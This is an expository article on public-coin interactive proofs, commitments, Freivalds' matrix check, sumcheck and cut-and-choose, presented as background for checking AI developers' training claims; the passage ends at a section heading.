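# Public random challenges issued after commitment, and their use in checking AI training claims

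## What does it mean for a challenge to be random but not secret?

A public random challenge is a question that a checker draws at random and shows to everyone, including the party whose claim it tests. The question doesn't need to be secret to expose a false claim, provided that the party can no longer change its answers once the question is drawn. Computer scientists have developed the theory since the mid-1980s, when they began to study how a weak computer could check the work of a strong one that it does not trust. Blockchains and outsourced computing now use the same methods. These methods may also help an outsider check a developer's claim that it trained an AI model on particular data with a particular amount of computing, without repeating the whole training run.

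Many familiar checks depend on a secret. An exam, for example, tests very little if the students have seen the questions beforehand. A checker who relies on a secret has to guard it for as long as the check stays in use, possibly against a company with far greater resources. A public challenge removes that burden, but someone has to make sure that the answers were fixed before the challenge was issued.

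### Provers, verifiers and the chance of error

The prover is the party that makes a claim and must support it. The verifier checks the claim, usually with much less computing power. In the textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, Thaler (2023) gives the example of a phone that monitors an untrusted supercomputer. The prover and verifier exchange messages, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects the claim.

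Because the verifier tosses coins, it can be wrong. *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins* (Goldreich and Leshkowitz, 2016) gives the usual definition. If the claim is true, some prover strategy must convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3 (completeness). If the claim is false, no strategy may convince the verifier with probability above 1/3 (soundness). The two fractions are a convention. The important number for any particular check is its soundness error, the highest probability with which it accepts a false claim.

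Suppose a prover claims that $(x+1)(x+2)$ equals $2x^2+4$ for every $x$. The verifier can check this without expanding the brackets by drawing a random whole number from 0 to 10, substituting it for $x$ and comparing the two sides. The claim is false, but it passes if the verifier draws 1 (both sides equal 6) or 2 (both equal 12). Two different quadratic expressions agree at two points at most, so a false claim of this kind passes with probability at most 2/11, which is the soundness error. If the verifier draws ten numbers independently and requires the two sides to match every time, the error falls to $(2/11)^{10}$, about 4 in 100 million.

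The calculation assumes that the prover wrote down its expression before the draw. A prover who knew the number would be 7 could claim the product equals $(x+1)(x+2)+(x-7)$ and be certain to pass.

### Fixing the answers

A prover can commit to a short answer by handing it over. For a large body of data, it usually hands over a cryptographic hash instead. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash (a collision). According to Thaler, finding a collision under a good 256-bit hash should take around $2^{128}$ evaluations. He describes a hospital that publishes the hash of its patient database and later wants to prove that it ran a specific analysis on those records. If the hospital changes even one record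 after publishing the hash, the database no longer matches it.

The published hash is a commitment. Thaler compares commitments to a locked box that the prover hands over while keeping the key. The box is binding if the prover cannot swap its contents afterwards, which protects the verifier. It is hiding if the verifier cannot look inside before the prover opens it, which protects the prover. A plain hash is more reliably binding than hiding. Suppose a bidder in an auction publishes the hash of 4,200. The bidder cannot later pretend that the bid was 3,900, but a rival can hash every number up to a million on a laptop and see which one matches. The bidder can prevent this by hashing the bid together with a long random string and revealing both at the end.

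A hash commitment is binding only if the prover lacks the computing power to find collisions. Theorists therefore call a check an "argument" if it is sound only against provers with limited computing power, and a "proof" if it is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power.

Often the verifier wants to see only one item out of many, and a Merkle tree makes this efficient. Thaler illustrates this with a commitment to the sixteen letters of "acommittedstring". The prover hashes neighbouring letters in pairs, which gives eight hashes, then hashes these in pairs, and continues until one hash remains. The prover publishes only this last hash, called the root. To open the twelfth letter, a t, the prover sends the t, its neighbour s, and three more hashes, one from each level between the letters and the root. The verifier uses these to recompute the root and compares the result with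 the published one. For a million items, twenty such neighbours are enough. A prover that could open the twelfth place both as t and as some other letter would have found a hash collision somewhere along the path. The opening also reveals the neighbouring s, so a prover that wants to keep other items secret mixes a random string into every leaf.

### A matrix product checked by hand

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. A prover supplies a matrix $C$ and claims that $C = AB$. The verifier draws a random vector $x$ and compares $A(Bx)$ with $Cx$. It multiplies $B$ by $x$ first and then $A$ by the result, so it never multiplies two matrices together. Take

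$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad AB=\begin{pmatrix}4&10\\10&20\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the vector be $x=(1,2)$. Then $Bx=(2,11)$ and $A(Bx)=(24,50)$. An honest prover's $C$ gives $Cx=(4+20,\;10+40)=(24,50)$, and the verifier accepts.

Now suppose that the prover learns beforehand that $x$ will be $(1,2)$. It looks for an error matrix $E$ with $Ex=0$ and submits $C=AB+E$:

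$$E=\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix},\qquad C=AB+E=\begin{pmatrix}6&9\\14&18\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four entries are wrong. But $Cx=(6+18,\;14+36)=(24,50)$, exactly what the verifier expects. The prover could multiply $E$ by a thousand and still pass.

Suppose the same prover submits the same wrong $C$ before anyone draws $x$. If the draw gives $(3,1)$, then $Bx=(6,8)$ and $A(Bx)=(22,50)$, but $Cx=(27,60)$, so the verifier rejects. The false product passes only if the second entry of $x$ is twice the first, as in $(1,2)$. If the verifier picks each entry from the integers 0 to 10, that is true of 6 of the 121 possible vectors.

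For the general bound, suppose $C$ is wrong, so some row of $E$ has a nonzero entry. If every entry of $x$ is fixed except the one that this nonzero entry multiplies, at most one value of the remaining entry makes the row's product with $x$ zero. A verifier that chooses each entry of $x$ from $N$ values therefore misses a wrong product with probability at most $1/N$. With entries of 0 and 1, the bound is $1/2$ for one vector and $2^{-k}$ for $k$ independent vectors.

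With $E$ fixed, as in this argument, few vectors fail to expose it. If $x$ is fixed first instead, it fails to expose infinitely many possible errors. So $(1,2)$ is a good test vector once the prover has fixed $C$, but revealing it earlier makes it worthless.

*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses the same ordering in its proof. In its design, a protected module can check matrix products that involve a graphics processor. The module freezes the candidate $C$ before deriving its test vectors. It also keeps those vectors secret, but the bound relies on the vectors being random and independent of the error, which is already determined once $C$ is frozen. The design also binds $A$ and $B$ to a ledger, because checking one product would be useless if the module then used another.

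The verifier's three matrix-vector products take about $3n^2$ multiplications for $n$-by-$n$ matrices, while recomputing $AB$ by the schoolbook method takes $n^3$. When $n$ is 10,000, that is 300 million against a trillion. Faster multiplication methods narrow the gap but cannot close it, because the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4, so recomputation by the best possible method takes on the order of $n^{2.25}$ operations. Several researchers have independently proved that a method can come arbitrarily close to this figure, among them Pass (2026), who gives an explicit construction in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. The result that no method can beat it comes from a preprint that OpenAI released in November 2026 along with a formalization of the exponent in the proof-checking language Lean. Maier (2026) explains the argument in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent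 of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, which would have left almost no difference in growth between redoing a product and checking it. The remaining difference, a factor of $n^{1/4}$, is small in theory but much larger in practice, since these results concern operation counts for very large matrices and do not change how fast real machines multiply.

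### Unpredictable, secret and confidential

The example helps separate some properties that discussions of verification often confuse. The challenge must be unpredictable until the prover has committed. If the prover can guess it, learn it early or influence the draw, the counting argument above no longer applies.

After the commitment, the challenge need not be secret. The verifier can publish $(3,1)$ for all to see, and the prover of the wrong $C$ can study it for a year without benefit, because the only useful thing to do with it would be to change $C$. Theorists call verifier randomness of this kind public coins: the prover sees each coin as soon as the verifier has tossed it. Private coins are those that the prover must not learn while the check is under way. (Random questions that hide nothing turn out to suffice for interactive proofs in general, as Goldreich and Leshkowitz explain.)

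The soundness of a check does not depend on keeping the prover's own data confidential. Provers have other reasons for confidentiality. A hospital has legal reasons to keep patient records private, and an AI company has commercial reasons to protect its model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Confidentiality does limit which checks a verifier can carry out, because Freivalds' test requires someone to multiply by $A$, $B$ and $C$. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a project on verifying the output of large language models, warns that an auditor who holds only a commitment to secret weights cannot run the test on them. The auditor needs the weights, authenticated openings of them, or some further proof technique.

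Unlike a public challenge, a password has to stay secret because it will be used again. In Thaler's opening example, Alice picks a password $x$, publishes its hash, and later identifies herself by showing that she knows $x$. If she does this by sending $x$ to Bob, he can impersonate her from then on. A public challenge is used only once, and by the time anyone can read it, the prover has committed and can no longer exploit it. The next claim needs a new draw.

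Freivalds' test can also be run with a secret that is reused like a password, and several systems do this. In *Adaptive Verifiable Coded Computing* (2021), a user wants a remote worker to multiply a fixed matrix $X$ by many different vectors $b$. The user draws a random vector $r$, computes $s=rX$, and keeps both for all later checks. For each answer $\hat y$, the user compares $r\cdot\hat y$ with $s\cdot b$. If $X$ has $m$ rows and $d$ columns, each check takes on the order of $m+d$ operations, compared with $md$ for the multiplication itself. The paper calls $s$ a "private verification key". The user must keep $r$ secret as well, because a worker who learns it can add any error $e$ with $r\cdot e=0$ to every later answer without the user noticing.

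*Slalom* (2018) uses the same trick for neural networks. A trusted enclave, a part of the processor that the machine's owner cannot read, hands the heavy multiplications to faster hardware and checks the results with secret random values. Because the values stay secret, the enclave can reuse them across layers and inputs, and using them for $n$ checks raises the soundness error by at most a factor of $n$. In *SLIP-SEC* (2025), the verifier likewise prepares its random vectors and the matching verification values before the other party computes anything.

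Keeping $r$ secret lets the user reuse it, which saves a lot of computation for some workloads. With a fresh public $r$ for every answer, the user would have to compute $rX$ each time, which takes as many operations as the multiplication the user wanted to hand off. A fresh challenge is worthwhile when one draw can cover many results. *Slalom* also includes a version of this, in which the verifier forms one random combination of a whole batch of inputs, runs the layer once on that combination, and compares the result with the same combination of the claimed outputs. Public challenges therefore suit large, committed batches of work better than a stream of single answers that must each be checked immediately.

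### What happens when the probe is public too early

In *Self-Verifying Measurement Records*, Alpay and Başaran (2026) measured what a prover gains from seeing the test vector in advance, in the context of performance benchmarks for graphics processors. They wanted a record that any reader could re-check offline from an archive, long after the original machine was gone. To make the re-check repeatable, the archive included the seed that a program uses to generate the random vectors, which they call probes. The seed was as useful to a dishonest benchmark producer as to an honest reader, because it in effect fixed the probes before the producer had committed to the results.

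Graphics processors round their results, so even a correct product does not satisfy $A(Bx)=Cx$ exactly. The two researchers therefore computed a residual, the size of $A(Bx)-Cx$ relative to the size of $Cx$, and accepted any product whose residual stayed below a tolerance. They set the tolerance at three times the largest residual from correct products on the same device. For 16-bit numbers on their main test machine, the tolerance was 0.000606. Flipping one bit in a correct product raised the residual to 0.00201, so the check rejected it.

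Then they built an error as in the 2-by-2 example, choosing $E$ so that $Ex=0$ for the published probe $x$. The error was 50% of the product's norm, a measure of its overall size. With the published probe, the altered product left a residual of 0.000236, about what an honest product leaves, and it passed. When they instead derived the probe from a hash of the claimed output, the residual of the same product rose to 0.636, some 2,700 times higher, and the check rejected it. The mathematics predicts both outcomes, but the results show that the attack works despite rounding on real hardware, and that a check sensitive enough to detect a single flipped bit can accept a product with a 50% error.

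Alpay and Başaran write that Freivalds' guarantee requires a probe that comes after the product and that stays hidden from the producer. Their own repair suggests a weaker condition. Anyone can compute a hash of the output, the producer included, so the repaired probe is no secret at all. It works because any change to the output also changes the probe. (A producer may still try one output after another until a convenient probe turns up, a weakness peculiar to challenges that come from a hash.)

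Even if the producer commits to the output before learning the probe, it could still hide a small error, because the check has to tolerate honest rounding. On an H200, a data-centre processor, the hidden error could be about 0.1% of the output with 16-bit numbers and about 0.5% with 8-bit numbers.

Comparing results from several machines does not remove the need for careful ordering. It would have helped against the first attack, because a second device that held the true product plainly disagreed with the corrupted one. To make the attack harder to spot, the researchers took four witnesses, copies of the computation that agreed to the last bit, and applied the same 50% corruption to each. The four still agreed with one another, and the published probe accepted them all. The probe derived from a hash of each claimed output rejected all four.

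## Does a verifier lose anything by showing its coin tosses?

Freivalds' test works with public coins because the prover has handed over the whole product before the verifier tosses them. In other checks, the verifier computes its question from coins the prover never sees, and it is not obvious that public coins could replace them. Two definitions of interactive proof appeared independently in 1985, one using public coins and the other private coins.

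In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) let the verifier toss its coins in private. The verifier computes each message from its coins and the conversation so far, and the prover sees only the message. The paper compares an ordinary proof to one written in a book, and an interactive proof to one explained in class, where listeners can ask questions.

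László Babai's version is the Arthur-Merlin game. King Arthur, the verifier, recognises the wizard Merlin's powers but does not trust him. Arthur can only toss coins and show the results. At the end, a fixed procedure called the referee decides the winner from all the moves. Babai and Moran (1988) explain that Babai wanted the smallest possible extension of ordinary written proofs that would cover certain questions about groups of matrices, while Goldwasser and her co-authors hoped to capture the widest possible class of claims that a weak verifier can check.

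A verifier with private coins can always reveal them, so private coins are at least as powerful as public ones. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote that they believed private coins were strictly more powerful. The best-known example from the following year seemed to support this belief.

### A proof that needs a hidden coin

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some pairs of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can easily show that two graphs are isomorphic by sending the relabelling. To show that they are not, the prover would have to rule out every relabelling, and in the 1980s nobody knew how to do this with a short written proof for every pair of non-isomorphic graphs.

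In *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson give a short protocol for proving that two graphs, $G_0$ and $G_1$, are not isomorphic. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, relabels its points at random, and sends the result, $H$. The prover must say which graph $H$ came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, $H$ matches only one of them, and a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If they are isomorphic, $H$ looks the same whichever graph the verifier picked, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. If the verifier sends 20 graphs made independently in this way and the prover must identify all of them, a false claim passes with probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million.

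If the prover can see the coin toss, it can repeat the result back to the verifier and pass every time, whether or not the graphs are isomorphic, so the soundness error rises from 1/2 to 1. Hiding the coin toss but showing the relabelling doesn't help, because the prover can undo the relabelling and see which graph the verifier started from.

Commitment let Freivalds' test work with visible coin tosses, but it doesn't help here because the prover has committed to nothing except the two graphs, and the correct answer is the coin toss itself. The 1985 paper by Goldwasser and colleagues has an example of the same type. To test whether $x$ is a non-square modulo $m$, the verifier sends either a random square or $x$ times a random square, and asks which it was.

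### Replacing the hidden coin with a count

The same fact also has a public-coin proof, in which the prover shows that a set is large. The set contains every labelled graph that the verifier could have sent as $H$, which means every relabelling of either graph. If the two graphs are isomorphic, they have the same relabellings, so the set is half as large as it would be if they were not.

Apart from a single point, the smallest graphs with no symmetries have six points. Two such graphs have $6! = 720$ different relabellings each, so the set $S$ has 1,440 members if the graphs are not isomorphic and 720 if they are. The prover could list all 1,440 members, but with 20 points the list would have almost five billion billion entries. The set lower bound protocol, which Goldwasser and Sipser developed from earlier work by Sipser, needs only one member of the set.

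First, the verifier picks a random hash function $h$ and a random target $y$, and announces both. The hash only has to scatter the members of $S$ evenly; unlike a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, it need not be hard to invert. A six-point graph has 15 possible lines, so 15 bits describe it. The verifier can draw a random 12-by-15 table $M$ of zeros and ones and a random 12-bit string $b$, and define $h(x)=Mx+b$, with all arithmetic modulo 2. Over the random choice of $M$ and $b$, any two different graphs hash to independent, uniformly random 12-bit strings.

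Next, the prover looks for a graph $H$ in $S$ with $h(H)=y$. If it finds one, it sends $H$ and the relabelling that produces $H$ from $G_0$ or $G_1$. The verifier checks the relabelling and checks that $h(H)=y$. The prover knows $h$ and $y$ and can search for as long as it likes, but it fails if no member of $S$ hashes to $y$.

There are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible targets. Write $p$ for the size of $S$ divided by 4,096. UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025), notes from a complexity theory course at the University of Illinois Chicago, derives bounds on the chance that the prover can succeed:

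$$p-\frac{p^2}{2}\;\le\;\Pr[\text{some member of }S\text{ hashes to }y]\;\le\;p.$$

The upper bound holds because each member hits the target with probability 1/4,096, and the chance that at least one does is at most the sum of these probabilities. That sum counts an outcome twice when two members both hit the target, and subtracting $p^2/2$ is enough to correct for all such pairs.

For the large set, $p$ is 1,440/4,096, or about 0.35, so an honest prover succeeds with probability at least 0.29. For the small set, $p$ is about 0.18, and no prover can do better. The verifier runs the test 1,000 times in parallel with fresh hash functions and targets, and accepts if the prover succeeds at least 230 times. The probabilities of wrongly accepting the small set and wrongly rejecting an honest prover with the large set are then each below one in a thousand.

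A graph with symmetries has fewer than $n!$ distinct copies, because some relabellings leave it unchanged. The usual correction is to count pairs instead, each consisting of a graph $H$ and a relabelling that leaves $H$ unchanged. A graph with more symmetries has fewer copies but more such relabellings for each copy. The two effects cancel exactly, so the number of pairs is always either $2n!$ or $n!$.

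As in Freivalds' test, the prover must fix its claim before it sees the random challenge, here $h$ and $y$. Otherwise, in a single run, it could try one isomorphic pair of graphs after another until it found a copy that $h$ maps to $y$.

### The Goldwasser-Sipser theorem

Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that any claim with a private-coin interactive proof also has a public-coin one, and that the new conversation is only two messages longer. This refuted the belief, which Goldwasser had shared the year before, that some claims could be proved only with private coins.

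The proof replaces "the verifier accepted" with "most coin sequences would make the verifier accept". If the original verifier tosses $\ell$ coins, there are $2^\ell$ possible sequences. A large share of them lead to acceptance if the claim is true, and only a small share do if it is false. The prover now has to show that the set of accepting sequences is large, and the protocol above seems suited to this.

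Applied directly, this fails. If the prover may choose its answer after the coin sequence is on the table, it can fit the answer to the coins, which is exactly how it cheated with the two graphs. So the prover has to settle on an answer to the verifier's question before anyone picks the coins behind that question. Sudan and Glasser (2007), in *Lecture 15*, lecture notes from MIT, describe how two rounds of counting achieve this for a proof with one question and one answer. In the simplest case there are $N$ equally likely questions:

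1. The prover states $N$, and the two parties run the set lower bound protocol on the set of questions. This leaves them with one particular question.
2. The prover gives its answer to that question.
3. They run the protocol again, on the coin sequences that would have produced this question and led the verifier to accept this answer. The prover claims that there are $2^\ell/N$ of them.
4. The second run ends with one coin sequence, and the verifier checks that it does produce the question and lead to acceptance.

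The two numbers in the prover's claim multiply to $2^\ell$. If the original proof had soundness error $s$ and the statement being proved is false, the true numbers multiply to at most $s\cdot 2^\ell$, whatever answers the prover gives. The prover must therefore overstate at least one of them by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{s}$. Repeating the original proof beforehand can reduce $s$ to, say, one in a million. One of the numbers is then too high by a factor of at least a thousand, which the set lower bound protocol easily detects.

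In general, the verifier is more likely to ask some questions than others. Goldwasser and Sipser group the questions into clusters, so that each question in a cluster comes from about the same number of accepting coin sequences. They then apply the counting to the cluster with the most accepting coin sequences in total. For a proof with many rounds, they repeat the procedure in each round.

A dishonest prover can exaggerate in each round because the verifier tests its claim about only one cluster. If all the accepting sequences lie in one cluster, the prover can claim almost as many in every other cluster without being checked. According to Goldreich and Leshkowitz, this shrinks the gap between true and false claims by a factor of about the number of coins in every round, so the original proof has to start with a very large gap. In their version, the verifier picks the cluster at random,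 with heavier clusters more likely, and the loss per round is only a constant factor. They also show that this method can't avoid a constant loss.

### When the challenge may come first

Arthur-Merlin games can also be used to study what happens when the verifier shows its coins too early. Babai and Moran wanted to shorten long games by letting Arthur move before Merlin instead of after him. They warned that this could give Merlin a decisive advantage, so they had the two play many copies of the game at once. Arthur makes an independent random move in each copy, and Merlin must then make the same move in all of them. A move that exploits Arthur's coins in one copy is very unlikely to do so in most of the others. Arthur then picks one copy at random, and the game continues on that copy. This method can halve the number of moves in a game, and any game with a fixed number of moves can be reduced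 to two, one by Arthur and one by Merlin.

Umans's lecture slides, *Interactive Proofs*, give the arithmetic for the simplest case. Suppose Merlin's message is 100 bits long and any one wrong message survives a random challenge with probability 1/2. If Arthur announces 140 independent challenges before Merlin sends his message, a given wrong message survives them all with probability $2^{-140}$. There are $2^{100}$ possible messages, so the chance that any wrong message survives all the challenges is at most $2^{-40}$, about one in a trillion.

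An early challenge is therefore safe if it contains enough randomness to catch any false message the prover could send. The work this takes grows with the length of the message and is impractical for large data. In Freivalds' test, if the verifier publishes 9,999 test vectors in advance, a false 10,000-by-10,000 product can still pass all of them. One more independent vector would rule this out, but checking 10,000 vectors takes as much work as multiplying the matrices. If the prover commits to the product before the verifier reveals the vectors, a few are enough.

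Babai and Moran point out that in the two-move game, a certified random string, such as the output of a Geiger counter, could replace Arthur's move, and later generations could then check Merlin's recorded reply. This doesn't work if Arthur has to move after Merlin, because Merlin must not know the string before he moves.

### Sumcheck

The set lower bound protocol requires the prover to search a huge set. Sumcheck, a later public-coin protocol, relies on algebra instead. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, by Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, introduced sumcheck, which lets a prover convince a verifier that a very long sum has a certain value.

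Take the polynomial $g(x,y,z)=x^2y+2yz+3xz$, which both parties know. The prover claims to have added up its values at all eight points where $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1. The true sum is 12. All the arithmetic is modulo 101, so that only the remainder after division by 101 counts. (The remainders modulo a prime form a field, in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.)

In the first round, the prover leaves $x$ open and sums over the other two variables to get $g_1(x)=2x^2+6x+2$. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=2+10=12$ and draws a random value for $x$, say 5. Since $g_1(5)=82$, the prover now has to show that the sum over $y$ and $z$ is 82 when $x$ is 5.

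In the second round the prover sends $g_2(y)=52y+15$. The verifier checks that $g_2(0)+g_2(1)=15+67=82$ and draws $y=4$, which gives $g_2(4)=223$, or 21 modulo 101. In the third round the prover sends $g_3(z)=23z+100$. The verifier checks that $g_3(0)+g_3(1)=100+123=223$, which is also 21 modulo 101, and draws $z=10$, which gives $g_3(10)=330$, or 27. It then computes $g(5,4,10)$ from the original formula, gets 27 again, and accepts.

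Each round uses a step that Lund and colleagues describe as reducing a check of a low-degree polynomial at two points to a check at one new point. Here the two points are 0 and 1, and the verifier draws the new point at random.

Suppose instead that the prover claims the sum is 13. The true $g_1$ would fail the first check, so the prover must send another polynomial, such as $2x^2+7x+2$, whose values at 0 and 1 add to 13. At $x=5$ this polynomial gives 87, while the correct value is 82. The prover has passed the first round, but it must now defend another false number. In the second round it can send $57y+15$, which at $y=4$ gives 41 instead of 21. In the third it can send $43z+100$, which at $z=10$ gives 25. The verifier computes $g(5,4,10)=27$ itself and rejects.

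The prover escapes detection only if the false polynomial and the true one agree at the random point in some round. If the verifier had drawn $x=0$ in the first round, both polynomials would have given 2, and the prover could have answered honestly from then on.

For the same reason, the prover must not know a round's random point before it sends that round's polynomial. Learning the point early in any one round is enough to get a false claim accepted. If the prover knows that $x$ will be 5, it can send $2x^2+62x+25$. The values at 0 and 1 are 25 and 89, which sum to 114, or 13 modulo 101, so the false claim passes the first check. At $x=5$ the polynomial gives 385, or 82 modulo 101, which is the correct value. The prover then sends the true polynomials in the remaining rounds, and the verifier accepts.

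Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If the field has $q$ elements, the prover escapes in any one round with probability at most $d/q$, and over $v$ rounds

$$\text{soundness error}\;\le\;\frac{v\,d}{q}.$$

In the example this is $3\times 2/101$, about 6 percent. A larger field makes it negligible. With 20 rounds of degree 3 over a field of about $2^{61}$ elements, the error is about $2.6\times 10^{-17}$. A sum that takes 20 rounds has over a million terms, but the verifier reads only 20 short polynomials and evaluates $g$ once.

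The verifier has to draw its random points from the whole field. Umans considers a verifier that draws only 0 or 1 and so reduces the claim to a single term of the sum. If the prover has misstated just one term, this verifier finds the error only when its coins lead to that term. With 20 variables, the chance of that is about one in a million. Almost every other point in the field would reveal the error.

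Sumcheck can check many claims that do not look like sums. To count the true/false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, the two parties turn the formula into a polynomial, for example by replacing "not $a$" with $1-a$ and "$a$ and $b$" with $ab$. The polynomial is 1 where the formula is true and 0 where it is false, so its sum over all assignments is the number that satisfy the formula. A prover can therefore show that a formula has no satisfying assignment by proving that the sum is zero.

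Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory bounded by a fixed power of the input's length, however long it takes. One such problem is deciding who wins certain board games with perfect play. Interactive proofs cannot handle problems outside PSPACE, because a computer with that much memory can run through every possible conversation and work out how often the verifier would accept. Together, these results give IP = PSPACE. The verifier's messages in Shamir's protocol are just random points, so the equation also holds with public coins. This gives a second proof that hiding the coins does not widen the range of provable claims.

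The equivalence depends on the verifier having a reasonable amount of memory. *Finite State Verifiers with Both Private and Public Coins* shows that when a verifier has only a constant amount of memory, even a constant number of hidden coins considerably enlarges the class of claims it can check.

### The price falls on the prover

Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem concerns which claims a prover can prove, and it sets no limit on the prover's work. In the private-coin proof about graphs, the prover only has to recognise which graph $H$ came from, but in the public-coin version it must find a relabelling that hashes to the target. For two 20-point graphs without symmetries, a brute-force search would cover about $5\times 10^{18}$ candidates.

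The original conversion makes the honest prover super-polynomially slower, meaning the slowdown grows faster than any fixed power of the input's length. This hardly mattered while theorists gave the prover unlimited computing power, but it matters a great deal for what they now call doubly efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in little more time than it takes to read the input. In 2021, Arnon and Rothblum asked in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs* whether a better conversion could avoid this slowdown.

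Their answer depends on whether there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. If such functions exist, no general method that treats the original proof as a black box can convert every doubly efficient proof to public coins and keep the prover efficient. This extends a result of Salil Vadhan from 2000. Conversely, if one-way functions of a certain kind do not exist, an efficient conversion exists for every doubly efficient proof whose soundness error is small enough. This is because the prover has to find coins that lead to a message with a given hash, which it could do quickly if it could efficiently invert functions.

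Anyone who relies on hash commitments already assumes that one-way functions exist, because an easily inverted hash function would not be binding. So the negative result is the relevant one for checks that combine commitments with public challenges. However, it concerns only general methods of conversion, and its proof uses a protocol that Arnon and Rothblum themselves call arguably contrived, so particular protocols may still convert to public coins with little overhead.

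In one favourable case, the prover can efficiently count how many coin sequences fit the conversation so far. The two parties then build the conversation bit by bit. Suppose eight coin sequences fit, and the prover states that five of them continue with a 0 and three with a 1. The verifier checks that five and three make eight, and picks 0 with probability 5/8. At the end a single coin sequence should remain, and the verifier checks that it produces this conversation and leads to acceptance. If the counts are exact, the soundness error doesn't increase, but the conversation now needs a round for every bit.

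The condition holds whenever the original verifier tosses so few coins that the prover can list every outcome. Arnon and Rothblum use this to convert an existing private-coin test of whether a graph is bipartite into a public-coin one. A graph is bipartite if its points can be split into two groups with lines only between the groups. The verifier reads only a small part of the graph and has to tell bipartite graphs from well-connected ones that are far from bipartite.

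The original conversion method keeps the number of rounds almost unchanged but needs many more coins. Leshkowitz (2022), in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs*, proved that any interactive proof in which the verifier tosses $r$ coins has a public-coin version with on the order of $r$ coins and $r/\log r$ rounds. For 1,024 coins, $r/\log r$ is about 100, even if the original proof had thousands of rounds. The public-coin version also never rejects a true claim.

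In Leshkowitz's protocol, the prover suggests long continuations of the conversation, each accounting for a sizeable share of the remaining coin sequences, and the verifier picks among them at random. Every couple of steps cuts the number of remaining sequences by a factor of at least $r$, so getting from $2^r$ down to one takes on the order of $r/\log r$ steps. A general improvement on this number would contradict common beliefs about how hard it is to prove that a logical formula has no solution. Leshkowitz does not try to limit the prover's running time, which may be exponential in $r$.

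None of these drawbacks apply to a protocol that uses public coins from the start. In the 20-variable sumcheck above, the honest prover evaluates $g$ about four million times, roughly four times as many as computing the sum alone would require. That modest overhead is one reason sumcheck became the basis of many protocols for delegating computation.

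## How does cut-and-choose catch cheating when the choice is public?

Cut-and-choose works on almost anything that a prover can make in many copies, whereas sumcheck works only on claims that the two parties can turn into a polynomial. The name comes from sharing a cake, where one person cuts and the other chooses. The prover prepares the copies and seals them, usually by committing to them. The verifier then picks some at random, and the prover opens those for inspection. If they are all sound, the two parties use the copies that stayed sealed. The verifier can announce its choice publicly because the prover has already sealed the copies and can no longer repair a bad one.

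Cut-and-choose suits items that can't be used once they have been inspected. Striking a match shows that it works but also uses it up, so a buyer strikes a few from the box and trusts the rest.

### Half-opened signatures

*Digitalized signatures* (Rabin, 1978) describes an early example, a scheme for signing electronic messages. The signer commits in advance to a list of secret keys, say 36. To sign a message, the signer encrypts it under every key and sends all 36 results. The recipient picks 18 keys at random, the signer reveals them, and the recipient checks that each one gives the right result. If the signer later denies having signed, a judge asks for all 36 keys and upholds the signature if more than 18 results are correct. Eighteen would not be enough, because the recipient knows 18 keys and could use them to forge that many results for another message.

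A signer who wants the recipient to accept a signature that the judge will later reject must produce exactly 18 correct results out of 36, and the recipient must open exactly those 18. There are about nine billion ways to pick 18 items out of 36, and only one of them lets the signer succeed.

In the 1980s, Goldreich and colleagues used the same idea to keep a verifier honest. In their private-coin proof about two graphs, the verifier sends a graph $H$ and the prover says which of the two it came from. A dishonest verifier could send an $H$ it had found elsewhere and learn something from the answer. In the improved version, the verifier must first show that it already knows where $H$ came from. It sends $H$ together with many pairs of graphs, each pair containing relabelled copies of the two originals in random order. The prover picks some pairs at random, and the verifier shows how it made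 them. For every other pair, the verifier shows how to relabel $H$ to get one of the graphs in that pair.

A verifier that could answer both requests for the same pair would know where $H$ came from. A verifier that doesn't know this can prepare each pair for only one of the two requests, so it has to guess the prover's entire selection. For graphs with six points, the protocol uses 36 pairs, and the guess succeeds about once in 69 billion attempts.

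### The chance of missing every bad item

Suppose the prover has sealed $M$ items, $b$ of them bad, and the verifier opens $s$ at random. There are $\binom{M}{s}$ equally likely selections, and $\binom{M-b}{s}$ of them contain only good items. The prover therefore escapes with probability

$$\Pr[\text{escape}]=\frac{\binom{M-b}{s}}{\binom{M}{s}}=\frac{M-b}{M}\cdot\frac{M-b-1}{M-1}\cdots\frac{M-b-s+1}{M-s+1}.$$

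The product on the right describes the same draw one item at a time. The first item is good with probability $(M-b)/M$, the next is good with probability $(M-b-1)/(M-1)$, and so on. Rabin's scheme is the case $M=36$, $b=18$, $s=18$.

If a verifier opens 100 of 1,000 items at random, a single bad item goes undetected 90% of the time. Ten bad items all go undetected about 35% of the time, and fifty do so less than once in 200 draws. To have a 99% chance of catching at least one of ten bad items, the verifier has to open nearly 370 items. If only one item is bad, it has to open 990.

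Random opening is thus good at finding widespread cheating but poor at finding a single bad item. To make undetected cheating less likely to succeed, a designer can open almost every item, repeat the check many times, or design the protocol so that a prover gains nothing unless it spoils many items.

### Three colours in locked boxes

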